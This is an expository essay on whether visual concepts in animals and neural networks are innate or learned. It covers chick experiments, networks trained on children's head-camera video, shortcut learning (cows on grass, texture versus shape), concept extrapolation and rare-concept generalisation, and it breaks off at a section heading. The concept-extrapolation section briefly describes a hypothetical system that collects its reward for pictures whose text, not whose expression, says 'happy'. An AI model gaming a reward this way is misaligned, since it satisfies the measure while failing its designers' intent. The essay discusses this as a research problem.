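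This is far from object permanence, which Pandey and colleagues did not test, but it makes the word "innate" harder to apply. On this account, the chick learns before hatching from data its own body produces, and evolution has shaped both the data and the learning rule. Under the definition used so far, an expectation the chick learned inside the egg is not built-in knowledge, but the arrangement that reliably produces it is.

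### Networks trained on what the chicks saw

Chicks also recognise objects after very little experience. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) set out to match an experiment in which each chick spent its first week with a single object that rotated through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chick chose between that object, shown from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one. The choice was difficult because a change of angle could alter the image more than a change of object. The chicks still recognised their object across all 11 new viewpoint ranges.

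To find out whether a network could do as well, the researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual chick moved around inside and recorded 80,000 images in each of four versions of the experiment, or a little over two hours of footage per version at ten frames a second. The researchers then trained vision transformers from random weights, without labels. Training pushed the network to form similar internal descriptions of images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other and different ones of images from other times. Images seen that close together usually show the same object, so this teaches the network to treat different views of an object as alike.

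For the test, the researchers froze each network and trained one more layer, with labels, to tell the two objects apart. When that layer was trained on 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint, all the transformers did as well as the chicks or better on the remaining one. They roughly matched the chicks even when the layer was trained on only one range. Untrained transformers did worst. The result undermines a common argument for innate object knowledge, that animals learn to recognise objects from too little experience for general learning to explain.

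The comparison favours the networks in one way, because the extra layer learned from thousands of labelled pictures of both objects and the chicks had no labels. When the researchers replaced it with a layer that learned without labels, the network still scored above chance, but that is a weaker result than matching the chicks. But the networks may have had less to learn from. The researchers roughly estimated that a chick sees about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming it takes in a new image every tenth of a second and sleeps half the time. A chick also chooses where to go and what to look at, while the networks received a fixed recording.

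Convolutional networks beat these transformers by 7.3 per cent after the same training. This mildly supports the weak nativist claim if the convolutional networks' built-in knowledge of space explains the gap, but Pandey and colleagues caution that they have not established the cause.

### Learning from a child's head camera

Researchers can't raise children in virtual chambers, so they use wearable cameras to record what children see. The SAYCam dataset contains recordings from three children aged about 6 to 31 months, usually made for an hour or two a week. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an early attempt to train networks on the dataset, estimated that the recordings amount to about one week of a child's visual experience.

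Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on almost 200 hours of video from one child. They tested them on nine tasks, such as naming objects and marking which parts of a picture belong to which kind of thing. For comparison, they used a similar network trained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The child-trained network averaged about 70 per cent of the ImageNet network's score, and an untrained network about 19 per cent. Networks trained on video from two other children did nearly as well as the first child's.

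The child-trained networks were weakest at handling objects. They depended more on the background than the ImageNet network did, and had trouble finding small objects. Orhan and Lake also trained networks to complete the bottom half of a picture. These got the colour, texture and rough outline right but could not draw convincing legs for a dog. The researchers suspect that a network needs to be shown objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the two cleanly. They leave open whether more data would be enough or whether the network needs a built-in bias towards objects.

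The best-known study of this kind added words. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of recordings from one child, aged 6 to 25 months, with transcripts of what people said nearby. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers v, and another turned each utterance into a list u of the same length. Training raised the probability of matching a frame to the utterance that went with it, out of all the utterances in the batch:

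p = exp(v · u / τ) / Σ exp(v · u′ / τ)

Here v · u is larger when the two lists are more alike, the sum runs over every utterance u′ in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best match. The loss is −ln p, as for the bird recogniser, plus a second term that does the same for matching utterances to frames. No step in this procedure is specific to objects or words for objects.

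In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's recordings, and had to pick the frame that showed one. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a widely used model trained on a vast number of captioned pictures from the internet, got 66.7 per cent on the same test, so some of the difficulty came from the frames. The network did only modestly on photographs of 64 categories of object from outside the child's world. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that current models don't need as much input as they get.

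A result from one child could be a fluke, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with all three children, using automatic transcripts and 41 categories. The best scores for the three children's data were 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score came from the data of a child who often wore the camera while the parents discussed things out of view, which gave the network little chance to connect words with things. Using about 3.5 times as much data from the first child raised accuracy on the original test only slightly, to 63.2 per cent.

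These networks processed the same recordings up to 100 times, in shuffled order, which no child can do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that such differences undermine any conclusion about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses part of this objection with a model that learned to connect words and things in a single pass through a child's recordings, in chronological order.

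### A model that finds objects by moving them

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) deals with another weakness of the earlier work, the need for labelled examples at test time. The researchers trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. The network received one full frame and a random 10% of a later frame, taken less than half a second afterwards, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it has to combine what things look like, which the first frame shows, with how they have moved, which the visible pieces of the later frame show.

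The researchers then tested the trained network by altering its input. To find an object, they shifted one small patch of the picture and had the network predict the next frame. Whatever moved with the patch counted as part of the same object. Without any labelled examples, the network came close to several systems trained on many hand-marked objects, and it identified which of two points was further away with more than 90 per cent accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it processed the video only once and in order of the child's age.

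Aw and colleagues also tested some simple physics with short clips of a hand moving one or two objects. Would an object move as a whole, for example, and would something resting on it move too? The network was right nearly every time in most categories. This was an easy test in some respects. The network saw where the hand would end up, and its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. The test left out object permanence, because a network that compares only two frames has no memory of what it saw earlier. (*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) makes a broader claim for learning from video.)

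The network's design mattered a great deal. V-JEPA 2, another video model, did well on the physics test after its usual training but not after training on the children's recordings. Aw and colleagues' network did much worse when training hid equal parts of both frames. They call their position "architectural nativism", the view that the network's design, its learning rule and the programs for querying it are innate, while all its information about particular scenes comes from experience.

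But the programs contain more knowledge than this description suggests. The rule that an object is whatever moves together is very close to one of Spelke's principles. The network learned from video which things move together, but the researchers supplied the rule. If evolution gave infants such a program, as Aw and colleagues think possible, many nativists would call it core knowledge.

### 230 models and a test of core knowledge

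Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of trained models in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and gave them to 230 multi-modal language models, which answer written questions about pictures and videos. To test object permanence, for example, they showed a ball under one of several cups, shuffled the cups and asked where the ball was. They repeated each multiple-choice question with the answers in every rotated order, so that a model could not gain by favouring the first option.

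The abilities are arranged by Piaget's stages of development. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for two models, OpenAI's o1 and QVQ-72B-Preview. o1 had the best average of the models listed, and QVQ-72B-Preview is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Stage | Ability | People | o1 | QVQ-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infancy | Telling where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 79 | 83 |
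| Infancy | Continuity of objects | 79 | 64 | 65 |
| Infancy | Object permanence | 88 | 57 | 53 |
| Infancy | Spatial layout | 76 | 61 | 70 |
| Infancy | Constancy despite changed appearance | 91 | 88 | 80 |
| Childhood | Intuitive physics | 92 | 75 | 59 |
| Childhood | Seeing from another's viewpoint | 92 | 55 | 83 |
| Childhood | Conservation of quantity | 89 | 78 | 81 |
| Childhood | Categories within categories | 72 | 75 | 45 |
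| Later | Understanding intentions | 82 | 88 | 31 |
| Later | Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 85 | 50 |
| Later | Tool use | 92 | 98 | 95 |

As its column shows, o1 matched or beat people on the later-developing abilities but fell well behind them on object permanence, which infants may have at five months. Li and colleagues stress this pattern and found the same tendency across the models as a whole. But the deficit did not take the same form in every model. QVQ-72B was much better at taking another's viewpoint than at understanding intentions, and several other models had similar profiles.

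Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of adjustable weights. For seven of the nine abilities from the first two stages, accuracy rose significantly less with model size than it did for the later abilities, and larger models were worse at taking another's viewpoint. Models that reason step by step before answering had no clear advantage. A short description of the concept being tested raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent, which suggests the models had some of the knowledge but did not always use it.

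A model may also reach a correct answer through a shortcut. To test for this, Li and colleagues devised *concept hacking*, which changes the detail that decides the answer and keeps the question and the rest of the picture the same. In one of their examples, a bridge looks narrower in the distance because of perspective. A model might say that the bridge is equally wide throughout because it understands perspective, or because that is the usual answer to such questions. A picture of a bridge that actually narrows would distinguish these explanations, since only a model that uses the visual evidence would change its answer.

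They made 45 such pairs. A model that gets both versions right shows some understanding of the concept, while one that gets only the original right has probably taken a shortcut. One that gets only the altered version right is more likely to have done so by accident. Most models scored above chance on both versions but below people, and hardly any did equally well on both. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions.

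This is good evidence that some high scores came from shortcuts. The evidence that larger models rely more on shortcuts is weaker, because Li and colleagues report no straightforward relation between a model's size and how vulnerable it is to the altered pictures. With only 45 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Every model in the study dates from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

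Models can compare better with children on tests without words. In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025), vision transformers had higher overall accuracy than three- to six-year-olds on a set of geometric concepts that Spelke and Véronique Izard had used with children. The transformers also tended to score lower on the same classes of concept that the children found hard. Li's models may therefore have done poorly partly because they lacked the ability to connect a written question with visual input.

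### What success and failure show about innateness

Li and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they lack the innate abilities that people have. Their test cannot establish this, because it measures what a model can do after training, not what it had before. Piaget thought that infants build up object permanence through experience, and the models may have missed the relevant experience, since a still photograph with a caption never shows a ball rolling behind a sofa and out again. The theory also suggests that later abilities should depend on earlier ones, but object permanence, continuity and spatial layout correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. Either the models acquired the later abilities in some other way, or they answered those questions by shortcuts too.

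A network's success is also limited evidence about how animals learn. If a network learns to recognise an object from a chick's visual input, that input contains enough information for a general learner, but the chick may still do so another way. Orhan and Lake point out that their networks learn by gradient descent, which brains probably cannot carry out in the same form, so animals might need more innate help than networks do.

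Other differences put the networks at a disadvantage. Children touch things, hear them fall and turn them over to see the back. The SAYCam recordings total about 40 days of waking life, so a network that does worse than a four-year-old has also seen far less. It is therefore too early to say that the head-camera models have reached the limit of what learning can do. They already recognise objects and link them to common words well enough to make the strong nativist claim about those abilities doubtful.

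Object permanence is harder for an empiricist to explain, because chicks raised in a world where objects teleported from one screen to the other still looked behind the screen where the object went in. The obvious next experiment is to train a network in the same world. A general learner ought to learn the teleporting rule, which was perfectly reliable, and look behind the opposite screen. If a network that had first trained on retinal waves looked where the chicks did, that would strongly support the idea that animals learn object permanence before birth. If it learned the teleporting rule, something other than retinal waves must sustain the chicks' expectation.

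## Why does a model learn a different concept from the one intended?

The chicks that watched an object teleport thousands of times kept to one rule even though everything they had seen contradicted it. A network without such a built-in expectation learns whatever rule fits its training data. Often several rules fit, and the one it learns may rely on a shortcut instead of the concept its makers intended.

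### The grass rule and the cow rule

Suppose we train a network to recognise photographs of cows, and in the training data every cow stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass. The network never sees a cow without grass or grass without a cow. Four rules based on cows and grass fit the training data perfectly, and they differ only in how they label those two cases.

| Answer "cow" if the picture shows | Cow on a beach | Empty meadow |
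| --- | --- | --- |
| A cow | Cow | No cow |
| Grass | No cow | Cow |
| Both | No cow | No cow |
| Either | Cow | Cow |

More photographs from the same distribution would also fit all four rules, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The number of rules that fit grows quickly with the number of features. If a fence appeared in exactly the photographs that had cows, six of the eight combinations of cow, grass and fence would be missing from training, and 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit.

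Real correlations have exceptions. Suppose grass appears in 95 per cent of 1,000 photographs with cows and in 5 per cent of 1,000 photographs without them. A model that learned to detect grass instead of cows would classify 95 per cent of these photographs correctly, but it would miss cows on a beach with no grass.

| Photographs | Grass rule gets right | Cow rule gets right |
| --- | --- | --- |
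| Training, 1,000 with cows | 950 | 1,000 |
| Training, 1,000 without cows | 950 | 1,000 |
| Beach, 100 with cows | 0 | 100 |
| Beach, 100 without cows | 100 | 100 |

The grass rule scores 95 per cent in training but 50 per cent on beaches, which is no better than chance. If a network could detect cows perfectly, the cow rule would make no mistakes in training, and the network ought to choose it. But no network can, because some cows are far away, behind hedges or facing away. If the detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of photographs of each kind, grass is the better guide in training.

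Using both features does not solve the problem. Suppose the detector fires on a photograph with no grass in it. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time makes the odds of a cow 9 to 1, while the missing grass makes them 1 to 19. If the two kinds of error are independent, we multiply the odds:

9/1 × 1/19 = 9/19

That is a probability of 9/28, or about 32 per cent, so the best answer is "no cow". This is correct for the population that the training photographs came from, because few of its pictures without grass contain cows. A network can therefore have a good concept of a cow and still answer "no cow" when one is present. If the cow is so close and clear that the detector alone gives odds of 99 to 1, the same calculation gives 84 per cent, and the network answers correctly. This would explain why a network might recognise the obvious cows on a beach and miss the less clear ones.

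Gradient descent gives a further advantage to the easy feature. Suppose the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that has learned only to detect grass, and gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer that usually goes with it, has an average loss of about 0.20. Three quarters of that loss comes from the 100 exceptions. Training could reduce it by improving the cow detector, but a network with millions of weights could also memorise those 100 photographs, which would improve its training score without helping it recognise cows on beaches.

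Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, link this to neural networks' bias towards simple features. Using an easy correlated feature leaves a network more capacity for other things. For example, a network trained to recognise insects from natural photographs may fail on unusual backgrounds because it associates foliage with insects. They expect such failures to persist however large models and datasets become, since no finite sample covers everything. That is probably true, but it leaves open how common the failures will be, which depends partly on the training data. If half the cows in the training photographs stood on grass and half on beaches, and half the photographs without cows also showed grass, then grass would not help predict whether a photograph contained a cow, and the network would not learn it as a shortcut.

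### Fur or outline?

Photographing cows in more places separates the cow from its background, but not features of the cow itself, such as its coat pattern and body shape, because these appear together wherever the cow is photographed.

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a technique called style transfer to combine the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another, so that a picture might show a cat with an elephant's skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) calls this the *cue-conflict* experiment and credits it with shaping much of the later debate. People mostly named the shape. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) reported that four image recognisers mostly gave labels that matched the texture, such as "elephant". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people named the shape about 96 per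 cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that texture is the easier feature because far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its boundary. A square object 100 pixels wide, for instance, covers 10,000 pixels, of which only 396 lie on its edge. He also said that a network begins by detecting small local features such as edges.

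Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape about 81 per cent of the time. The network's design had not changed, which suggests its reliance on texture came largely from the training data.

But the score they used can mislead. It is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers together, and it ignores every answer that matches neither. Consider two imaginary networks tested on 100 pictures:

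| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80% |

Network B recognises no more shapes than network A and has only become worse at textures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes this criticism of cue-conflict tests and proposes a stricter test, which rearranges the same set of small patches to make pictures of objects from different categories, nine in all. A network that registers only which patches are present has to give both arrangements the same label, so it can be right about at most one of them. The best scores came from vision transformers trained without category labels or on pictures paired with text, so some networks do combine the parts of a picture into a whole.

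*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* goes further and rejects the 2019 conclusion. The study suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell, rather than making two features compete. It concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on *local* shape, meaning small stretches of contour. Psychologists had found something similar with silhouettes. Scrambling an object's overall shape while keeping its local features cut people's accuracy to 28 per cent but left the networks' labels the same. People had no difficulty with small changes along the contour, but these changes stopped the networks from identifying the object.

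The two sides therefore disagree less than one would expect from the titles. Kriegeskorte himself described texture as shape at a fine scale, and by that description a network that relies on short stretches of contour is doing much the same thing as one that relies on texture. Both sides find that convolutional networks are weak at using the overall form.

### Cats made of crosses

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in *iScience*. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes several versions of the pictures. Some were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame,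 which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the versions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* quotes He's conclusion that current vision models are not entirely like people, despite training on huge numbers of photographs that people took.

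In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the cat or the butterfly easily, but most of the networks failed, giving labels such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode". All four are among the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a dataset used to train many image recognisers. A shape made of crosses looks a little like chain mail, so that label makes some sense as a description of the surface. A person asked what the picture shows assumes the question is about the animal, but a network trained on ordinary photographs has rarely had to distinguish an object's shape from its surface.

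Models trained on pictures together with text were a partial exception, with accuracy much closer overall to the human pattern than that of ordinary image recognisers. According to dpa-AFX, they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested shape alone. This broadly fits the anagram results, because the best networks on that test could still fall short of people on silhouettes. However, the news reports do not give the size of the gap, and a deficit of three percentage points would mean something very different from one of thirty.

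In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on captioned images, matched or exceeded human accuracy. CoCa also reproduced the order of difficulty most common among the individual people in the study. But a network could match a person's accuracy on ordinary photographs by using fur where the person uses the outline, and only an unusual picture would reveal the difference. Li and colleagues' test of core knowledge, which they call concept hacking, uses altered pictures on the same principle.

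Depth cues are another example. Shading and inner contours help people differently depending on whether they see an object from a typical or an unusual angle, which suggests that people use these cues to work out its three-dimensional shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* looked for the same pattern in three networks, one convolutional and two transformer-based, and found that the cues did not affect them the way they affect people.

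More data may close part of the gap. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) broke the outlines of objects into disconnected fragments and showed them to 50 people and more than 1,000 models. People remained highly accurate when very little of the outline was left, while most models did little better than chance. The models that came closest to people had trained on very large datasets and, like people, recognised objects more easily from fragments that follow the direction of the contour. The researchers think networks can learn this tendency from enough data, so it need not be built in.

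*CNNs Don’t See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) takes the opposite view of convolutional networks. Kayyam, who works at the chip company BrainChip, argues that their bias towards texture comes from their design, and that neither more data nor altered training pictures will remove it without new designs that relate distant parts of an image. The repainted photographs are a counterexample, since training on them raised ResNet-50's shape score from 22 to 81 per cent. Kayyam could reply that a network can raise its score by becoming less sensitive to texture, and the anagram test partly supports this reply. His argument is harder to extend to vision transformers, which can relate distant patches from the first layer onwards but still did worse than people in the New York study.

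### Keeping several candidate concepts

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, treat all these failures as examples of a wider problem. In an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong defines the two terms they use. *Model splintering* happens when the features on which someone built a concept or goal break down in a new situation. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept sensibly to that situation.

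His main example is a set of pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". A system receives a reward for producing pictures that count as happy. As long as expression and text always match, it makes no difference whether the reward refers to the expression or the text. Then the system gains the ability to change the text and can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". The concept has splintered, and if the system learned to go by the text, it will keep collecting its reward for the wrong pictures.

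Armstrong and his colleagues turned this into a benchmark. When a system encounters pictures in which expression and text disagree, it has to produce candidate interpretations of the original labels, in this case one classifier for expressions and another for text. It can wait for more evidence or ask a person before choosing between them.

In the cow example, a program might train two classifiers at the same time, with the combined loss

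L = L₁ + L₂ + λA

L₁ and L₂ measure how badly each classifier fits the labelled photographs. A measures how much the two agree on a second, unlabelled set, and λ sets how strongly training discourages agreement. If the second set contains cows on beaches and empty meadows, one classifier can learn to rely on cows and the other on grass, because both fit the labels but they disagree about the new photographs. A person then labels one photograph of a cow on a beach, which rules out the grass classifier. If λ is too large, though, the two classifiers will also disagree about ordinary photographs of cows on grass, which were never ambiguous.

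Many candidate rules can fit the same training data, but Armstrong argues that unlabelled data show which ones are worth keeping. In another of Armstrong's examples, the system learns from pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, which in training are either both zeros or both ones. A person sees two possible rules, going by the top digit or going by the bottom one. But the system could also use the upper left curve of the top zero, or any other piece of either digit, so there are hundreds of usable features. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits no longer match and the system needs a rule for each. If no picture shows the left half of a digit without its matching right half, the system can ignore the distinction between the halves.

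This works only if some of the unlabelled pictures show cows apart from grass. If every cow in the training pictures, labelled or unlabelled, is on grass, the data provide no basis for keeping a second candidate concept.

A critic could object that this renames a familiar problem, since the cow on the beach is an ordinary case of distribution shift and engineers have long known that correlations in training data can break. Armstrong accepts that such cases belong to the same continuum. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is plainly still a car. At the other end are changes in the whole description of the world, where it may be unclear what the right answer is. His example is temperature, which began as a matter of how hot or cold a day feels. The descendants of that concept include a quantity in physics, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the sensation itself, which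 neuroscientists study.

The reply works for cases like temperature, which go beyond covariate shift because the old concept has two legitimate successors and the right answers may change. The objection still holds for cows on beaches, since everyone agrees what a cow is and the new term adds nothing to the diagnosis. For that case, Armstrong and Gorman contribute a procedure that reveals the ambiguity before anyone relies on the classifier.

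There is still little theory behind the procedure. Armstrong's formal version translates a concept's old features into the features of a new model and compares the predictions. For example, the gas laws relating pressure, volume and temperature follow statistically from a model of identical bouncing atoms, so moving to that model only refines the old concept. If the gas contains several kinds of atom, the predictions may no longer match, which would reveal an error in the old description. But Armstrong told AXRP that the framework is so general that he can easily construct cases where extrapolation succeeds or fails. He thinks experiments will have to show which are more common.

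Armstrong acknowledges that his most ambitious hope is also unproven. If a system learns about happiness from videos of happy people, "make videos of happy people" will fit its training perfectly. He believes that a system with a good model of the world could also find another interpretation, that the videos stand for actual people who are happy. Its makers could then rule out the first interpretation without having to write a complete definition of happiness.

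### When built-in knowledge favours the wrong feature

A learner with built-in knowledge would avoid shortcuts if that knowledge happened to favour the intended feature. An expectation that objects move as wholes would help a learner distinguish a cow from the grass, because the cow walks and the grass stays where it is. The same expectation might also have helped Orhan and Lake's networks, which were trained on headcam video from children and relied heavily on backgrounds. But it would not help a learner choose shape over texture, since a cat's fur moves with the cat.

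Some built-in knowledge may even make a shortcut more likely. The early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that nearby points in a picture belong together. This may be one reason convolutional networks did better than transformers on the chicks' recordings, but Kayyam blames the same design for convolutional networks' reliance on texture.

Shape can also be the wrong feature. A program that tells wool from cotton should ignore the garment's outline, so a strong built-in preference for shape would hinder it. In Armstrong's pictures, an innate interest in faces, such as infants may have, would steer a learner towards the expression and away from the text. That would be a mistake if the people who labelled the pictures wanted a program that reads captions.

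## How well do models handle rare, unseen and recombined concepts?

Even a model that learns the intended concept may have trained on very few examples of it. A bird recogniser could have trained on 10,000 photographs of robins and three of red-necked grebes. In use, it may also be shown a species that was absent from its training data, or a familiar bird with an unfamiliar property, such as a white crow. Training on a large part of the internet might solve these problems by leaving very little out. To find out, researchers have counted how often concepts occur in such data, and have trained smaller networks on data that omits some combinations of concepts.

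### Ten times as many examples for each step in accuracy

A model does a task *zero-shot* when it is given no examples of that task. CLIP, for instance, can sort photographs of animals without being trained for that purpose. The user supplies a list of names, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the photograph. The animals are not necessarily new to CLIP, because many of the captioned pictures it trained on may have shown them.

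In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks. Most were objects, animals and scenes, with some activities such as brushing teeth. They counted how often each concept appeared in five collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned pictures. One search looked for the concept's words in the captions, and another used an image-tagging network to find the concept in the pictures. A captioned picture counted only if both searches found the concept in it.

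The researchers compared these counts with the performance of 34 models: ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about b percentage points. This table illustrates the pattern with invented figures, using b = 10.

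| Examples in pretraining | Accuracy (illustration) | Further examples needed for the next 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

On this line, 90 per cent accuracy would take 10 million examples of a single concept, and few concepts have nearly that many. More than two thirds of those on the list were extremely rare for the size of the collection. Mostly the same concepts were rare in every collection, so merging collections would not help much. Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 versions of CLIP they tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for the more powerful versions.

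Models might score higher on common concepts because the training data is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures for those concepts, rather than because of frequency itself. To check this, the researchers looked at a model whose makers had removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, out of 200 million. Its accuracy was much lower overall but still followed the same kind of line when plotted against concept frequency. So did the accuracy of models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a different mix of concepts.

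Rare concepts may also be harder. Many in the rare set are bird species or aircraft types that differ only in small details, and a learner could confuse them even after thousands of examples. A concept that is rare on the internet need not be rare in the artificial pictures, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

### Why "zero-shot" seldom means "never seen"

Udandarao and colleagues also reported accuracy on the concepts for which they found no examples. The table shows the results for one CLIP design, trained on four different collections.

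| Collection | No examples found | 1–10 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4% | 12% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16% | 26% | 46% | 57% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 21% | 25% | 39% | 46% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 52% | 52% | 61% | 71% |

With the smallest collection, the model almost always failed on concepts with no known examples. With the largest, it got about half of them right, no worse than it did on concepts with one to ten examples.

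The most likely explanation is that many of the zeros are wrong. The researchers set the tagging network to label a concept only when its confidence score was high, which avoids false matches but misses real ones. A photograph of a grebe captioned "morning on the lake" would also go uncounted, because the caption doesn't name the bird. A search like this will miss more examples in a larger collection. Because of these missed examples, Udandarao and colleagues left the zeros out of their main graphs.

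A model can also get some unseen concepts right. The red-necked grebe, for example, had a count of zero, but its name describes the bird. A model that knew what grebes and red necks look like could choose that name from a list of species. That would be a real success at recombination, but not at recognising something wholly new.

In the table, for concepts with one to ten known examples, the same design got 12 per cent right after training on the smallest collection and 52 per cent after training on the largest. Pictures of other things seem to have helped, much as a birdwatcher who knows 300 species can learn another from one photograph. It is hard to say how much they helped, because a concept with five known examples in LAION-400M may really have had hundreds. The straight line describes how accuracy varies between concepts within one collection, and a larger collection can raise the whole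 line.

Removing a concept before training is a better test of how a model handles new concepts than counting examples, which cannot settle the question. In a web collection, this would mean finding every example with the same imperfect searches used for counting. Researchers have more control over artificial data. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built thousands of tasks from a small set of modules. Each module was a set of weights, and each task added a few modules together to make a small network. A larger network received a description of the task and had to reproduce the small network's outputs. The larger network generalised poorly if a module was missing from every training task. It also did noticeably worse when some modules appeared only rarely, but having a few very common modules did no harm.

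A model's failure on a module missing from its training data is unsurprising, since nothing else in the data indicated what the module did. A person would fail too. The kiwi is different because it has a beak, feathers and two legs, so a learner can draw on what it knows about other birds. Removing an item from the training data is therefore most informative when the learner could have worked it out from what was left. Weather researchers have run a similar experiment by removing strong storms from a model's training data.

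### "Jump twice" after learning only "jump"

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack *systematicity*, the ability to apply what one knows about some combinations to all others of the same form. A person who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested this claim in an experiment called SCAN.

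In SCAN, a network translates simple commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation.

After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network carried out 99.8 per cent of the rest correctly. Another network got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent of the commands, or roughly 840. The networks could therefore recombine words that had appeared in many combinations during training.

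Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" by itself, along with every command that used only the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. Inside one of these networks, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but that of "jump" was not close to any other, so the network had no way of treating "jump" as another verb of the same kind.

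"Turn left" was much easier. Networks trained on this command only by itself could carry out about 90 per cent of the longer commands containing it. The action of turning left also occurs in the response to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce it in many contexts. Even so, one network made strange mistakes, such as handling "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left".

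The "jump" test is also less fair than it looks, because the training data fit both the rule that "jump" works like "run" and the rule that "jump" only ever occurs alone. Lake and Baroni accepted that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added combinations that included "jump" to the training data. The best network got 38.3 per cent of the other "jump" combinations right after training on eight different ones, and 88.4 per cent after training on 32. People would need far fewer, but this is a difference of degree, which fits the weak nativist claim better than the strong one.

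*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tried to make the test fairer by asking for new phrases, such as "jump around right", made only of words that had appeared in other combinations during training. Recurrent networks still failed. Convolutional networks did better, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

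### Training a network to recombine

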